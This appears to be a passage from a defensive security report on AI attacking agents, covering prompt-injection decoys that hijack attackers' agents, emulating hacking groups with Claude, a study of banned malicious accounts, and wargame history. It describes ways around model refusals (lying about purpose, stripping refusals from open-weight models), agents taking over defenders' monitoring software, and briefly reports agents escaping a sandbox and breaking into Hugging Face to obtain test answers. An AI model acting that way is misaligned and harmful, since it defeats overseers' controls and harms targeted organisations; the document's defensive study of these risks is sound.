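Some defenders have tried to exploit weaknesses in AI agents that people don't have. Mantis, a defence from 2024, uses prompt injection to hijack the attacker's agent. It sets up a decoy service that looks easy to break into and puts instructions in the decoy's responses. These instructions can lead the agent to disrupt its own work or, in the active version of Mantis, to open the attacker's computer to the defender.

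*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) added methods that exploit models' biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into units. These methods hide valuable systems behind misleading information, plant fake passwords to attract models, and trap agents in endless loops. Most of these techniques don't need prompt injection. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the defence protected all 11 practice machines in its tests.

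These traps did not stop newer models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 13 traps of the kinds used in the two earlier projects into 15 web applications with known flaws. Four models attacked each application three times. They succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, both without any defence and with all 13 traps in place, and each model's total was also unchanged.

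The agents' records show why. They ignored six of the 13 traps, including the prompt injections, because these were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time. They dropped five more after one or two checks, and the other two did not distract them from an attack that was already working. Wang and colleagues tested these traps as rivals to their own system, so another team might have placed them better. Even so, a defence that depends on a particular weakness in a model may stop working when the developer fixes that weakness.

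### Decoys that adapt to the attacker

Wang and colleagues' system, AgentSnare, builds the decoy while the attacking agent explores it. A hidden link leads to what looks like a maintenance login. If the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent has been doing. Another program records every invented fact, so a password or file looks the same when the agent returns to it.

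| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 |
| Cowrie, a scripted honeypot | 9 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, which adapts its answers | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents never broke into a real application protected by AgentSnare. They spent about half of their actions inside the decoy, and in 648 of the 724 cases where they reported success, their evidence came from the decoy. A version of Rouxii that used GPT-5.4 and looked for signs of deception broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, and none when AgentSnare protected them.

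However, AgentSnare leaves the real application open to attack, and each agent had only 200 actions. A defence that uses up half of a limited budget is partly a friction defence. An attacker with 2,000 actions, or with many instances starting from different places, might still get through.

Roh and colleagues also tried to block the real route of attack. Before an attack, two AI agents read the application's code, predict where an intruder would strike, and design fake pages and passwords. A router then monitors each visitor. Once a visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

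The defence was tested on 40 web applications with critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the real applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke into 20 without it and none with it, though only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 other applications not used in the design, ARTEX went from 15 break-ins to zero.

ARTEX could still hack. Its attack worked on the copy in 26 of its 60 attempts against the basic version of the defence. It also reported some planted secrets as genuine, in a few cases while calling another item in the same report a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, so defenders can't expect planted secrets to fool every model.

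The router needed a median of six requests, or about 27 seconds, to identify ARTEX as an attacker. But in the experiment each attacker sent all its requests through one connection. An attacker who changed identity would look like a new visitor. Agents with 100 addresses could send about six requests from each, or about 600 in total, to the real application and share what they learned. Roh and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that simply blocks the same visitors, which might have protected the applications just as well.

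Ghifiardi made this kind of comparison with a small open-weight model. When a page on the target leaked a real password, the model used it to steal records in all 20 runs. The model failed in all 20 runs when Ghifiardi removed the leak, and again in all 20 when he replaced the real password with a fake one. The fake password therefore prevented no more theft than removing the leak did, but it identified the attacker in 19 of the 20 runs. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored decoys placed near a real leak and went straight for the real password.

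These results come from several generations of models. Wang and colleagues mention GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as models that could build decoys, but neither Wang's group nor Roh's tested those two models as attackers.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A defender who knows that a visitor is an AI agent can respond faster and choose suitable decoys. Roh and colleagues' router treated a visitor as suspicious if five of its last 20 requests were for pages that did not exist, which is common when an agent guesses addresses. Other researchers have set up honeypots on the internet that use prompt injection and the timing of replies to detect AI agents. These signs show that a visitor is probably a machine, but a patient operator could slow an agent down to imitate a person.

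Legitimate visitors may also be agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent with permission to use the system already had the correct password, but it found a decoy password, used that instead and was locked out. The rule that only an intruder would touch a decoy assumes that legitimate users are people following their normal routine. The hospital's appointment agent might touch one only because it was looking for a quicker way to finish a task.

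*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues) proposes giving legitimate agents credentials that operators of critical infrastructure can check cryptographically. It also suggests honeypots for studying malicious agents, AI systems that sort alerts, and a shared exchange where AI developers and cloud companies could report attacks. Credentials would help a hospital distinguish its suppliers' agents from unknown ones, but an approved agent that started to misbehave would still have valid credentials.

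### Testing each control without its human limit

A red team can use these findings to check one control at a time. (A control is any measure that protects a system, from a locked door to an alarm.)

1. **Write down why the control works.** Complete the sentence "An attacker will fail here because…" for each one. If the answer mentions time, boredom, staff, fear or attention, the control relies on a human limit. If the answer is "because they don't have the key", it is probably a hard barrier, and the team should check whether the key is really out of reach.
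2. **Remove the limit and test again.** The team can run an agent with a realistic attempt budget, or simply give human testers what the tedious work would have produced. Ghifiardi did this when he handed the attacker a valid password, so that the test would measure the alarm and not the difficulty of getting the password.
3. **Compare the result with a simpler defence.** If the team is testing a decoy, it should also run the test with the underlying flaw repaired and no decoy, to see what the decoy adds.
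4. **Decide what to do with the control.** The organisation can replace it with a hard barrier, add an alarm or accept the risk.

For the hospital, the list might begin like this:

| Control | Human limit it relies on | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure maintenance program on the scanners | Nobody will spend weeks learning it | Give an agent a copy and 200 hours of computing, or give the testers a complete manual |
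| Help desk that asks callers personal questions | Callers have no time to research every employee | Give the testers the answers for 50 employees |
| Alerts that a person reads each morning | An intruder needs days to reach the backups | Run the whole attack overnight and record when someone responds |
| Supplier's login, trusted after years of good service | Nobody will behave well for that long | Give the testers the supplier's login on the first day |
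| Fake administrator password | Only an intruder would use it | Let the appointment agent work nearby, then try several attacking models, with and without a warning about decoys |
| Encrypted backups, with the key kept offline | None | Try to reach the key, for example through the staff who hold it |

A control that fails the new test may still be worth keeping. If an obscure program forces an agent to take 100 extra steps, and each has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the hospital has a 63% chance of noticing the attack before the agent gets through. The obscurity helps by giving the alarm more chances to work, but it would add almost nothing if nobody responded until morning.

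Controls that depend on a machine's weaknesses need testing against attackers who may lack them. The hospital should try a trap for AI agents on a human tester, who will ignore instructions meant for a model, and on an agent with a human adviser. It should repeat these tests whenever an important new model comes out.

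## Can adversary emulation reproduce an AI attacker?

Repeating a known attacker's behaviour tests a defence well if investigators have recorded what made that attacker dangerous and the attacker will behave similarly next time. Neither condition is certain with an AI attacker.

### How red teams copy a known group

MITRE's plan for imitating APT29 is a well-known example of adversary emulation. APT29 is researchers' name for hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a well-resourced group that breaks into a network and stays there. MITRE used the plan to test security companies' products and published the results in 2020.

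MITRE's analysts matched each action in public reports of the group's intrusions to an ATT&CK technique. When a detail was missing from the reports, such as the exact command, they chose a plausible one. They then arranged the techniques into two scenarios of ten steps each. In the first, the group sends phishing emails to many people, and one of them opens a program whose file name contains a hidden character that makes it look like a document. The attackers quickly copy whatever files they can find, decide that the victim is worth more effort and install a quieter set of tools. In the second, the attackers choose their victim carefully, and their program inspects the machine first. They then slowly take over the whole domain.

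An adversary emulation plan gives the commands for each step, so different teams can run the same attack. Observers score the defence on each action by whether a security product recorded nothing, recorded raw data that an analyst would have to find, or raised an alert that named the tactic or technique.

In this script, the attackers install the second set of tools only after seeing that the victim is valuable. But MITRE made the decision to install them when it wrote the plan. The plan records what the group chose in the past but not how it chose, an omission that matters little if the group has stable habits.

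MITRE's free program CALDERA can run much of such a plan without a person typing the commands. Testers install a small program on machines in the test network. This program is called an agent, but it only carries out orders. Each action is a ready-made command labelled with its ATT&CK technique, and a component called the planner picks the next one. If one command finds a password, a later one can use it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, note that researchers working on CALDERA recognised early on that testers cannot plan a whole attack in advance because they do not know what they will find. CALDERA can therefore choose between actions, but only those that somebody has already written.

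MITRE is also extending emulation to AI, but with AI as the target rather than the attacker. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which MITRE runs with industry partners, plans CALDERA plugins for attacks on AI systems, and its first scenarios plant malicious instructions in company chatbots.

Threat-led testing adds intelligence about the organisation under attack. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out how banks and other financial firms should do this. An intelligence provider first reports on who might attack the firm and how. A red team turns the report into scenarios and attacks the firm's live systems, while only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together. Under an EU law that has applied since January 2025, important financial firms must undergo such a test about every three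 years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack.

Twelve weeks is long enough to run a ten-hour attack, like the one Unit 42 investigated, 200 times in a row. The three-year gap between tests is a bigger problem. In *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, Yin (2026) argues that static emulation tests quickly become obsolete, and attackers can switch to a new AI model on the day it comes out.

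### What 832 banned accounts had in common

An emulation plan usually treats an attacker as a list of techniques. To test how well such a list indicates danger, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

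They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them keeps such cases visible. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

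Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques a user employed had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Squaring these figures shows that each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Whether people used Claude through the chat interface, the programming agent or their own software made no measurable difference.

The stage of the attack mattered more. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% developed tools such as malware. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

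GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. GTG-1002 differed in its scaffold, which let Claude carry out the techniques one after another and decide what to do next. A red team that copied only the 30 techniques would be emulating a much less dangerous opponent.

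Part of this result follows from how Anthropic designed the score. The model's contribution counts towards the score, so a group that hands most of its operation to the model will score high almost by definition. The weak relationship between score and skill may also come from the sample, which leaves out skilled attackers who avoided detection or used other companies' models. The comparison of technique lists is less open to this objection because it relies only on GTG-1002 having run a large autonomous operation with an unremarkable list.

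### The missing entry in ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues could match every observation to an ATT&CK category, but found no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack by itself, changes direction based on what it finds, or acts without human involvement.

In August 2026, MITRE's page on GTG-1002 listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning for weaknesses and creating a back-door account. One entry records that the group gained access to an AI system. Another describes servers that coordinated several tools at once and preserved the state of the operation between sessions, which is the closest the page comes to describing the scaffold. MITRE filed that entry under Compromise Infrastructure: Server. A red team working from the list of techniques alone would know to set up a server, but would not know that the attacker used it to preserve the operation's state.

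The study used version 18 of ATT&CK, and MITRE has published two major releases since. Version 19, released in April 2026, split the tactic of evading defences into two, one for hiding from them and one for damaging them. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, version 19 also added techniques for asking public AI services about a target and for generating content such as fake job advertisements. In both techniques, AI helps an attacker with research or writing.

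Version 20 followed in October with what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees counts nine additions to the part for organisations' networks in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. They include two forms of prompt injection and a technique called Anti-Automation Evasion, which has two sub-techniques. The Japanese news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (Mimura, 2026) also mentions data theft through AI agents and the theft of passwords made for single applications. These and new variants of two older techniques appear to make up all nine. None describes an agent that plans and runs an attack, so the gap seems to remain.

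Another technique might not fill this gap, because techniques describe single actions, whereas orchestration determines which action comes next. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and say Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. Attack Flow, a tool described on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page, turns the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. It would preserve the order of GTG-1002's actions, but would show only the path the agents took at one victim, and they might take a different path at the next.

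### AI agents in the role of known groups

Red teams can also let an AI agent play the attacker. Balassone and colleagues, most of them at the security company Alias Robotics, tried this with five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44, which work for Russian intelligence services, the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They wrote a prompt for each group from its ATT&CK page and had the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, play all five.

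The agents attacked two cyber ranges. One imitated a technology company, with about 20 machines and few internal barriers. The other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack. The defender was either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model of the researchers' own. The researchers ran each combination of group, range and defender once, for 20 attacks lasting up to five and a half hours.

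All ten attacks on the company succeeded, and the agents took over between 2 and 12 machines. On the other range, nine of the ten attacks took over no machines, and the tenth took over two after the defender's session had ended. The choice of group never affected whether an attack succeeded.

Balassone and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. Precision was the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the group's ATT&CK profile. On the company network, it varied from 55% for Lazarus to 80% for APT29, whose two attacks used 41 different techniques, 33 of them in the profile. Coverage was the share of the profile that an agent used, leaving out techniques that the range made impossible. It was only 4% to 34%.

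The paper draws conflicting conclusions from these figures. It cites the agents' precision as evidence that individuals can now pass for a state's hackers, but it also says that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The second conclusion is better supported, because an agent can achieve high precision by doing what most groups do. Every attack began with scanning, searching for network services, and guessing passwords, and all five profiles include these techniques. The experiment also had no attack without a persona for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the resemblance came from the prompts.

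The groups differed mainly in the later stages, for example in how they stole and reused passwords. But in eight of the ten attacks on the company, the agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own software for monitoring and controlling machines, using passwords that nobody had changed. This step was in none of the profiles, and it made the agents' commands look like ordinary administration.

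Balassone and colleagues saw the agents use no encrypted control channels and make no attempts to erase evidence, although three of the groups they imitated are known for such precautions. The defenders took between eight minutes and about two hours to notice the attacks they detected. They never noticed four of the attackers, including one that made more than 80,000 password guesses. An attack can therefore go undetected because the defender is inattentive, so evading detection doesn't prove that a red team's agent imitates a stealthy group well.

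Easy imitation would make it harder to work out who is behind an attack. Governments use attribution to justify sanctions and criminal charges, so one state might give its agents another state's profile to shift the blame. These agents would probably not have fooled a careful investigator, because they wrote no custom malware, which is often among the best clues. A more immediate problem is that attackers using the same model and tools may look alike.

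This similarity is useful to a red team preparing for AI attackers, because the agents' shared habits, such as looking for default passwords on security software, describe such an opponent better than APT29's profile does. However, the habits may be specific to Opus 4.6 or to the researchers' scaffold. A preliminary test with another scaffold showed similar precision for two of the five groups, but every attack in the main experiment used the same scaffold.

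### Building an attacking agent in pieces

In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026), Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, proposes that red teams stop relying on manual exercises alone and each build an attacking agent to simulate the tools that real attackers are developing. A team would start by automating one part of an ordinary exercise, such as the search for a way in, and keep the result as a module. It would add another module in the next exercise and eventually connect them through an orchestrator, a program that decides which module to use and when.

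At the hospital, the testers might start with a module that searches stolen emails for passwords. The next year they could add one that moves between machines, and then let an orchestrator run both overnight. People can check each module before it runs unsupervised, which is important on a network that patients depend on. But because the modules come from exercises designed by people, an agent assembled this way may search only where the testers used to search. It would then be more like CyberStrikeAI, which follows a fixed sequence, than like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

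Fabian wants the exercises to answer questions that a manual test cannot: whether defenders can distinguish an intruder's agents from those that employees use, whether they detect an attack almost as soon as it happens, and whether their countermeasures wait for a person's approval. Fabian also warns that the tools an organisation installs to help its own agents will help an intruder's agents too. For example, if the hospital writes a clear guide to its systems for the appointment agent, the guide could save attackers hours of exploration.

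### Will spies delegate less than criminals?

Fabian predicts that attackers will differ in how much they leave to agents. Groups that pursue particular targets will be reluctant to delegate, because an unpredictable agent may attract attention, expose an expensive tool or lose access that took months to gain. Ransomware gangs and criminals who sell access to networks care more about volume and speed, so they will accept some mistakes.

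Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 20 steps, and each carries a 1% risk of discovery if a person does it and a 3% risk if an AI agent does. Using an agent lowers the chance of finishing unnoticed from 82% to 54%. That is a serious drawback for a spy with one irreplaceable target. But a gang that can attack ten times as many organisations by using agents would still have more than six times as many successes.

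The known cases do not settle whether adversary emulation can reproduce an AI attacker. The espionage group GTG-1002 left most of the tactical work to Claude, but its operators made the riskiest decisions themselves. In September, *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that both state-linked and criminal hackers were adopting agents. Jones (2026) covered one campaign in November in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*. That month Google warned that agentic attack tools had brought the threat to an "inflection point" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns*).

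Spies use AI, but they may still delegate less to it than criminals do. The most careful groups are the least likely to be caught, so investigators may have missed them. A red team can test both possibilities without knowing how much spies delegate. It can run the same agent once with a person approving each risky step and once without, and see which version is harder for defenders to stop.

### How closely can a red team's agent match the attacker's?

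Fabian admits that there is little concrete intelligence about the agents real attackers are building. A red team could therefore spend a year building an agent unlike any that attackers use. The scaffold alone can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5 in the university test by Lin and colleagues.

But an AI attacker is easier to copy than a human one in one respect. Testers can download CyberStrikeAI and run the same software as the criminals, while they can only imitate the officers of a Russian intelligence service. If an attacker combines a public scaffold with an open-weight model, the red team may be able to reproduce almost all of the opponent. It would still lack the attacker's private changes and, in the CyberStrikeAI case, would not know which model the criminals used. Testing several models would show how much the choice of model matters.

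The red team's model may also refuse to attack. Anthropic automatically blocks requests for ransomware or large-scale data theft on its most capable models, and has a verification programme for defenders whose work resembles an attack. Criminals can lie about their purpose, as GTG-1002's operators did, or remove the refusals from an open-weight model. In August 2026, Fabian expected open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of the leading models of the time within six to 12 months.

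If a model refuses to continue halfway through a test, the result is evidence about its developer's safeguards, not the hospital's. The testers should record the remaining steps as untested. They can then try those steps with an open-weight model, though a weaker model may fail where the attacker's would succeed. It is safest to get permission to use a leading model and to run an open-weight one as well.

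The hardest problem is that an agent can replan. Human groups do this too, but they tend to reuse old methods, and emulation depends on that reuse. Fabian expects attackers to become more willing to discard tools because AI makes new ones easy to produce. The takeover of Velociraptor also shows how an agent can depart from expected behavior, since a red team that faithfully followed any of the five profiles would not have tried it.

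A red team can respond by giving an agent the same goal, model, tools and budget as the attacker and letting it find its own route. This makes the test less repeatable. Suppose an agent reaches the backups in 60% of its attempts. The hospital changes a setting, runs the agent once more and sees it fail. That would happen 40% of the time even if the change did nothing. Five failures in a row would be good evidence that the change worked, because they would otherwise happen only about 1% of the time.

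A fixed script avoids this problem because it makes the same moves each time, so it remains the better way to check whether a repair works or an alarm still sounds. Free-running agents are better for finding attack routes that nobody has thought of, and the red team can turn each successful route into a new script.

### What to add to the plan

A plan for an AI attacker should set out how the agents work as well as what they might do. For the agents of Colin's ransomware gang, the hospital's testers could write the following:

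| Item | Plan based on Colin | Plan based on the gang's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | Three testers | 20 instances, with the model and scaffold named |
| Pace | Working hours for ten days | Ten hours without a break, starting on a Saturday evening |
| Retry rules | Give up on a route after a few failures | Try a failed step up to 100 times from the last foothold, then change route |
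| Shared memory | The testers talk to each other | A common file of passwords, results and failed commands, which each new instance reads first |
| Stopping rules | Stop after two weeks | Stop on reaching the backups, losing all access or spending $3,600 |
| Human approval | Colin makes every decision | A person chooses the hospital, and the agents decide the rest |

The budget follows from the other figures, since 20 instances working for ten hours at $18 an hour each cost $3,600. The rest are guesses, which the testers should base on recorded attacks where possible and otherwise vary. Retry rules and shared memory deserve the most attention, because an attacker who can save progress needs far fewer tries. Running the agents once with the common file and once without it would show how much the hospital gains by changing stolen passwords quickly.

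The test also needs stopping rules separate from the attacker's. A human tester understands why the rules of engagement put machines connected to patients off limits, but an instruction in a prompt may not stop an agent looking for a way around obstacles. Even a sandbox failed to contain OpenAI's agents. The hospital should therefore block the agents from reaching those machines at the network level and let a person cut off every instance at once. It should run the agents at full speed only on a copy of its systems and slow them down on the real network.

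Finally, testers should record not only whether an alert appeared, but also when someone acted on it and what the agents had reached by then. The fastest detection in Balassone and colleagues' experiment came after eight minutes, but the attacker went on to take over all 12 machines it could reach, including the defender's. If testers scored only whether an alert appeared, that defence would score well, and so would the hospital's, even though nobody read its alarm.

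## How have wargames represented opponents who do not think like their planners?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for each side and umpires work out the results. Armed forces use wargames to learn how an opponent might respond to a plan, so someone has to decide how the player representing the opponent should think.

### Mirror-imaging

People who know little about an opponent often assume that it will do what they would do in its place. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes two examples in the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*. In 1977, many American analysts dismissed evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa because they could not think of an enemy on whom South Africa could use a nuclear weapon. In 1998, experts failed to predict India's nuclear tests, having assumed that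 its new government would fear American economic sanctions.

Heuer's remedy is role play, in which an analyst acts out the part of a foreign leader while colleagues play the other parts. He thinks that just imagining how the leader might react is not enough. A useful game can take a single day and start from one invented intelligence report. Heuer accepts that analysts with no insight into the other side may have to rely on mirror-imaging, but he warns them not to put much confidence in the result.

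Role play works less well for an AI opponent. A player taking the role of an Indian minister can draw on history, on people who know the country and on a lifetime of dealing with other people, but nobody has been one of several hundred copies. A player who asked "what would I do if I were the agent?" would probably not have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face, because few people would commit a serious crime to find the answers to a test.

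Mirror-imaging is one of several ways red teams fail. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) reviewed red teams across the US Department of Defense, whose record the board's chairman called "mixed at best". Some teams did not take the job seriously, or lost their independence by trying to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others had so little contact with the people whose plans they were testing that those people ignored them. Teams that played an enemy could also give it their own culture, or lack the talent to challenge the other side. Most of these failures do not depend on who the opponent is, so a red team that plays a swarm of agents can fail in the same ways as one that plays a foreign general.

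### Millennium Challenge 2002

One of the board's examples was Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame held the previous summer. It cost $250 million, lasted three weeks and involved 13,500 people, combining 42 computer simulations with real troops at nine sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. The command wanted to test rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that a force with detailed knowledge of its enemy would combine military, diplomatic and economic pressure to break the enemy's will quickly, without first wearing down its army.

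The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. A Blue team of 350 people, led by Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, played the United States. A Red team of 90 played a regional commander who was apparently no longer under his government's control. Most people understood Red to be Iraq or Iran (Zenko, 2015, *Millennium Challenge*). General Buck Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead Red because he considered him "devious". Kernan promised beforehand that Red would be free to choose its moves and able to win.

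Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes his strategy. He tried to keep Blue unsure who controlled his forces, and used terrorists and pirates whose goals differed from his own. He planned to attack American ships and aircraft on their way into the region. He also had chemical weapons. Because Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers direct aircraft with flashing lights. He gave his officers general orders that they could carry out without further instructions.

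The exercise staff had to estimate how Blue's bombing would affect these communications. They assumed that once Blue destroyed parts of the network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. A modern Western force might well have done so. Van Riper's report calls this mirror-imaging and notes that Blue's own database had information about Red's methods. The staff corrected the assumption only after detailed briefings.

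Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. The US government had recently announced that it would attack threats before they materialised, so he decided to strike first. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. When Blue's ships were in range, Red launched missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. Zenko reports that the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defensive radar and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

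The controllers put most of the fleet back into the exercise. According to Van Riper's report, they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and based this number on how many ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They also forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops.

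Later interventions went further. When Blue could not gather enough troops to capture four islands, the controllers scripted the surrender of the forces on two of them. Blue could not find Red's commander either, so the controllers scripted his location and had Blue's special forces kill him on 9 August, as planned. Van Riper had given up command of Red six days into the exercise and was by then serving as an adviser.

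### An opponent who was out of character

Van Riper also asked to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not match the persona created for Red's commander. Van Riper objected that the command's own threat specialists had supplied the persona he was using, and that it was clearly willing to use chemical weapons in those circumstances. According to Zenko, Kernan told Van Riper, "You are playing out of character," when Van Riper complained about the controllers' orders.

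A persona is supposed to help a red team think like someone else, but here the controllers used it as a reason to overrule the red team. The same could easily happen in a test against an AI attacker. If a tester proposed that the hospital's appointment agent might start collecting passwords, a manager could reply that an appointment program would never do that. If the enemy were human, the tester and manager could at least argue from the person's past, but a new model has hardly any, so such objections mostly reflect the manager's own expectations.

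The Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) records a press briefing at which Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. He said the command had to test particular ideas in a fixed time and had the transport planes for only 36 hours. In a real war, US troops would land somewhere else or wait for a chemical to disperse. In the experiment they could do neither, so the controllers did not allow the chemicals.

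Kernan also blamed the simulation for the loss of the fleet. The real ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the computers placed the virtual ships in matching positions, so the fleet was in plain sight of Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because the defences kept firing at simulated commercial traffic.

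According to Van Riper's report, the exercise staff discovered that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by such a missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. This correction does not account for the ships' positions, so the 19 sinkings are weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. They are better evidence that Blue was not prepared for the attack, although its own analysts had reported on 15 July that Red seemed to be training for one.

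The scripting is less in doubt. Kernan denied that the command had decided the result in advance, but the command admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". The Defense Science Board judged the event "more demonstration than experiment". In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) describe the event as a standard example of how not to run a wargame. Anderson had been on the Red team. Zenko adds that Van Riper was not neutral, since he distrusted the new ideas and wanted to expose their flaws. Bell, who lost the fleet, thought Van Riper had done exactly what a red team should.

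The controllers could not practically send 13,500 people home after the first battle. But they could have recorded Red's victory as a result, explained why they were resetting the game, and carried on. Kernan said that in a pure simulation the staff can stop, go back and run an event again.

One rule from Millennium Challenge would be especially misleading in a game against an AI attacker. Red could not start any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because the exercise lacked the staff to run around the clock. An attacker that does not sleep would lose much more than half its advantage under this rule, because the fewest defenders are awake during those hours.

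### Opponents without a name

Red teams can avoid arguments about what a particular enemy would do by playing an invented opponent. During the Cold War, the US Army's training centres imitated Soviet units. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Army developed a composite opposing force, which combines weapons, organisation and tactics from several countries with those of guerrillas and criminals. According to the Defense Science Board, an office called the Red Franchise guided this work from 1999. The office wrote an account of the conditions in which the Army might have to fight over the next 20 years and an instruction manual for the units that play the enemy.

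A composite opponent can surprise soldiers who have studied only one country's army, since it may pair one country's missiles with another's ambush tactics. But it is a limited model of an AI attacker because all of its parts come from human forces. Combining the techniques of five hacking groups produces a more varied group of hackers, but not one that can make 1,000 attempts in a night.

The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in its 2001 defence review. Under this approach, planners concentrate on how an adversary might fight rather than on who it might be. They start from what is technically possible and use intelligence about particular countries as a supplement.

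The Defense Science Board's most successful example of red teaming was a Navy programme that began in the early 1970s and looked for ways to find American missile submarines. Its analysts worked from physics and from what was practical at sea, and left out cultural and political differences. If a submarine produces a detectable trace, any opponent with the right sensor can find it. The programme lasted for decades, which the board credited to steady funding, good staff, access to details of the submarines, and a direct line to a senior official who could order changes.

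The organisers of a missile defence programme chose people who knew little about the subject, out of concern that experts were overlooking simple countermeasures. They gave about six young officers and civil servants, most of them recent engineering graduates, a problem such as how to get a missile past American defences. The participants received no secret information and used commercial software, ordinary machine tools and electronics that anyone could buy. They often built their designs, and several reached flight tests. The programme completed more than a dozen such projects, although the board could not tell whether they had much effect on the missile defences.

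This is close to giving an AI agent a goal, a budget and no script. The hospital could run a similar test cheaply by asking a few recent computer science graduates to reach the backups without telling them about Colin.

Critics of capabilities-based planning complained that it gave planners no way to decide how much defence was enough. Almost any threat could come from some opponent, and nobody can afford to prepare for them all. The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons argued in the journal *Survival* in 2006 that when planners give up on prediction, decision-makers still predict, but through unstated hunches about the future. A made-up opponent also has no real politics, so soldiers who train against it learn little about what would make a particular government back down. The Army has since returned to named countries for part of its training material, with manuals on North Korean tactics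 in 2020, Chinese tactics in 2021 and Russian tactics in 2024.

The criticism also applies to AI attackers. A list of what agents can do would have included breaking into Hugging Face and thousands of other companies, but the agents' task pointed to Hugging Face in particular. The hospital should therefore begin with the routes that exist, as the Navy did, and then ask what each agent is trying to achieve and which routes would serve that goal.

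### When an AI plays

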